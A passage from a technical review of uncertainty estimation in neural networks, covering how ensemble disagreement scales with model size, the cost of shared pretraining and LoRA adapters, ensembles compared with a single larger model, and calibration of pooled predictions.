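More speculatively, a single wide network may already work like an ensemble, because each layer averages over many units. Several wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. When Kirsch made ten networks wider on handwritten digits, their disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell while accuracy stayed about the same. Detection of unfamiliar images, here pictures of clothing, still improved slightly. Even a small amount of disagreement can distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones if it is larger on the unfamiliar ones.

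Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network by learning which weights to keep in each. The smaller networks disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained networks did. This is weak evidence that the wide network contained an ensemble, because the extraction procedure rewarded the smaller networks for being different. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible. The main experiments use toy problems and image classifiers, not language models.

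Other vision results are mixed. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that mutual information under Monte Carlo dropout fell slowly as vision transformers grew. In ResNets, an older type of image classifier, with 12 to 60 million parameters, mutual information rose with size when they trained with IVON but showed little trend with dropout. The effect of size therefore depends on the method used to approximate the posterior.

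Their language experiments varied the amount of data but not model size. With Laplace-LoRA on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, uncertainty stayed flat as they added fine-tuning data. They suggest that the much larger pretraining corpus had already determined most of what the model would learn. That fits the view that an adapter posterior captures only a small part of a model's uncertainty, but the experiments don't show how that part changes with model size.

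### Disagreement and error at different rates

A decline in disagreement would matter less if the model's error declined just as fast. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore measured both, using 72 groups of public pretrained models and web text collected in August 2026, which most of the models are unlikely to have seen in training. They split the loss above the floor, the loss of a perfect predictor, into the ensemble spread and the error that remains after pooling. Each part roughly follows a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

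$$\text{spread} \approx c\,N^{-\gamma} \qquad\qquad \text{remaining error} \approx A\,N^{-\alpha}$$

For the Qwen models, $\gamma$ is 0.118 and $\alpha$ is 0.276. A model ten times larger therefore has $10^{-0.118}$, or 76%, of the spread, but only $10^{-0.276}$, or 53%, of the remaining error. The table gives the same calculation for the other families. Its last column gives the spread's projected share of the loss above the floor for a model with one trillion parameters. The ranges in that column come from different estimates of the floor.

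| Family | Sizes fitted | Spread kept at 10 times the size | Remaining error kept | Projected share at 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 0.4 billion | 63% | 52% | 19% (12–23%) |
| DataDecide, C4 data | 76 million to 1.3 billion | 69% | 57% | 17% (10–20%) |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | 0.2 to 1.3 billion | 70% | 55% | 19% (11–23%) |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 to 15 billion | 76% | 53% | 33% (17–42%) |
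| Delphi | 0.4 to 10 billion | 63% | 47% | 20% (11–25%) |
| Character-level models | 0.9 to 170 million | 83% | 68% | 13% (11–14%) |

If the spread is 15% of the loss above the floor at one model size, then with the Qwen exponents it would be about 20% in a model ten times larger and 27% in one a hundred times larger. Averaging would remove a growing share of that loss, but the amount removed would still fall by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in model size.

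The Qwen result is the most favorable to averaging but also the hardest to apply to posterior samples. Each pair combines a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model of similar size, so the two differ in training data and methods as well as random seed. Delphi gives a cleaner test, with three seeds at each of 11 sizes, and its spread falls faster. In every family, the projection is to a trillion parameters, far larger than the models Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used for the fit.

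Difficult tokens help to explain why the spread falls so slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by their entropy under a separate model, OLMo-7B. As models grew, the spread fell quickly on easy tokens and slowly on hard ones, so the hard ones made up a growing share of it. Extra training data had little effect after an early phase, as did extra context after the first few dozen tokens. On specialised text, including chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs, the spread could be several times higher than on web text.

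### The unknown floor

The spread's share of the error depends on the floor, though the spread itself doesn't. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor at 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss of any model they tested.

Their published losses for Delphi show how much this matters. The smallest models have an average loss of 0.665 nats per byte and a spread of 0.031. The largest have a loss of 0.446 and a spread of 0.016. Dividing the spread by the loss above each assumed floor gives these shares:

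| Assumed floor (nats per byte) | Share at 0.4 billion parameters | Share at 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share falls as the models grow if the floor is zero, but rises steeply if the floor is high, because the largest models then have little error left above it. For the public families, the trend reverses at a floor between 0.14 and 0.20. A floor that low is below the estimated range, but that range depends on the assumed power laws.

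It is also unclear from the data which quantity follows a power law. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could fit one to the total loss above the floor about as well as to the remaining error. If the total followed a power law with the fitted exponents, the spread would eventually exceed the total, which is impossible because the spread is part of it. At least one of the laws would have to stop holding before then, so we can't predict exactly from the small models what happens in very large ones.

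### Models with a shared history

The members of a LoRA ensemble share all of their pretraining. To measure what this costs, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models, copied them partway through pretraining and continued each copy with the remaining data in a different order. If the members share a fraction $f$ of their training, the proportion of spread lost, compared with models trained separately from the start, is about

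$$0.857\, f^{\,0.445}$$

Members that share half of their training lose about 63% of the spread, and members that share nine tenths lose about 82%. The formula must fail when members share all of their training, because it predicts a loss of only 86% but identical models have no spread. The formula is also based on one original model and one independent comparison at each size, and the largest model had 170 million parameters.

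Adapters reduced the spread further. Starting from a checkpoint five eighths of the way through training, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the remaining text. These pairs had between a quarter and half the spread of pairs of copies trained from the same checkpoint with all their weights updated, and only 9% to 18% of the spread of independently pretrained models. Raising the adapters' rank to half the network's width improved the individual models, but the adapters still had less than half the spread of the full copies. Even when their predictions were pooled, two adapters predicted worse than a single full copy.

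If independent models have a spread equal to 15% of the loss above the floor, adapters that keep 9% to 18% of that spread would have a spread equal to only about 1% to 3% of the loss above the floor. The same concern applies to Laplace-LoRA and SWAG-LoRA, which describe the region around a single adapter.

These adapters, however, continued pretraining on the same kind of text, while most Bayesian adapters learn a new task from a small dataset. On such small datasets, much of the overconfidence arises during fine-tuning, after the adapters have diverged. Sampled adapters can therefore make different predictions after training on 640 Winogrande questions, even in a large model whose pretraining errors they all share. This helps explain why adapter posteriors reduce overtraining so well and why their advantage shrinks with more training data and fewer passes over it.

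### Several models or one larger one

Training several large models separately would avoid the problem of shared history, but a developer could spend the same resources on one larger model. Suppose the alternative to $S$ models with $N$ parameters each is one model with $SN$ parameters, trained on the same data. Writing $a$ for the size of the part of the loss that falls with model size, the ensemble wins when

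$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{S}\Big)\, c\,N^{-\gamma} \;>\; a\,\big(1-S^{-\alpha}\big)\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The left side is the reduction in loss from pooling, and the right side is the reduction from the larger model. If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the left side falls more slowly, so the ensemble must eventually reduce the loss more than the larger model does.

Ensembles may overtake a single larger model only when their members are very large. For two Pythia models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the crossover comes between about 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member, depending on the floor. For DataDecide models, with training compute matched, the range is 20 to 750 billion. Most of the ensembles they measured on web text had a higher loss than the single larger model.

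For one measured pair of models, the benefit of pooling depended on which single model the pair was compared with. The two DataDecide models, with 371 million parameters each, had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte. A single model with 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of data, did worse, at 0.5650. But a model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data and with nearly the same total compute as the pair, matched the pair's loss. All of these models were partway through their training schedules, so none had reached the lowest loss possible for its compute.

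Ensembles look better when data are scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with unlimited compute but only 200 million training tokens. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters for many passes over the data, with weight decay up to about 30 times stronger than usual, then extrapolated from the trend.

| Training recipe | Lowest loss, measured or projected |
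|---|---|
| One model, usual weight decay | 3.75 |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with training tuned for pooling | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number and size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of just three of the smaller models beat the projected limit for one model. The best ensembles used members trained for more passes with less weight decay, which overfitted each member more than would be ideal for a model used alone. Choosing each member for its own validation loss can therefore give a worse ensemble.

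A single model can keep most of an ensemble's reduction in loss without needing more compute per prediction. Kim and colleagues used eight 300-million-parameter models to generate training text for one new model of the same size. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model. But the new model is a point estimate, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

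Pooling also improved the maths scores of a larger pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, after copies of it were trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight pooled copies averaged 40.6% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 35.8% for one copy and 39.2% for a model trained on 73 billion tokens. The copies shared all of Llama's original pretraining, so pooling can still help when models diverge late in training.

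### Lower loss without better calibration

None of these comparisons shows that ensembles would make a large base model better calibrated. Kim and colleagues report loss and accuracy in their main experiments, and a lower loss can come from better information about the next token without any change in calibration. For the largest Delphi models, pooling three members lowered the loss by 0.0108 nats per byte, while the best correction to a single member's confidence lowered it by only 0.0006. Almost all the benefit of pooling must therefore have come from better information about the next token, unless there were calibration errors that none of the corrections could fix.

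Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also applied their corrections to geometric pools of the character-level models. The corrections improved the pools about as little as they improved the individual models, so the pools were also nearly calibrated. Arithmetic averages of calibrated models, however, tend to be underconfident, so a developer who averages large base models this way may need a temperature below 1.

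Disagreement may still help identify the predictions most likely to be wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict how far the predictions of smaller Qwen models were from its predictions in each context. For the largest pair, with about 14 billion parameters per member, disagreement explained 54% of the variation in this distance, while the entropy of one model explained 10%. Disagreement also did better than entropy in the largest Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi models, but entropy did better at every size in the character-level models.

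Part of that advantage comes from how the test is constructed. The members' average divergence from any reference equals their spread plus the pool's divergence from the reference, so the spread is one component of the quantity it is supposed to predict. The reference also comes from the same family as the Qwen models, so a mistake they all share would not count as an error. A test on questions with known answers would show whether a large model's spread identifies its mistakes better than entropy does.
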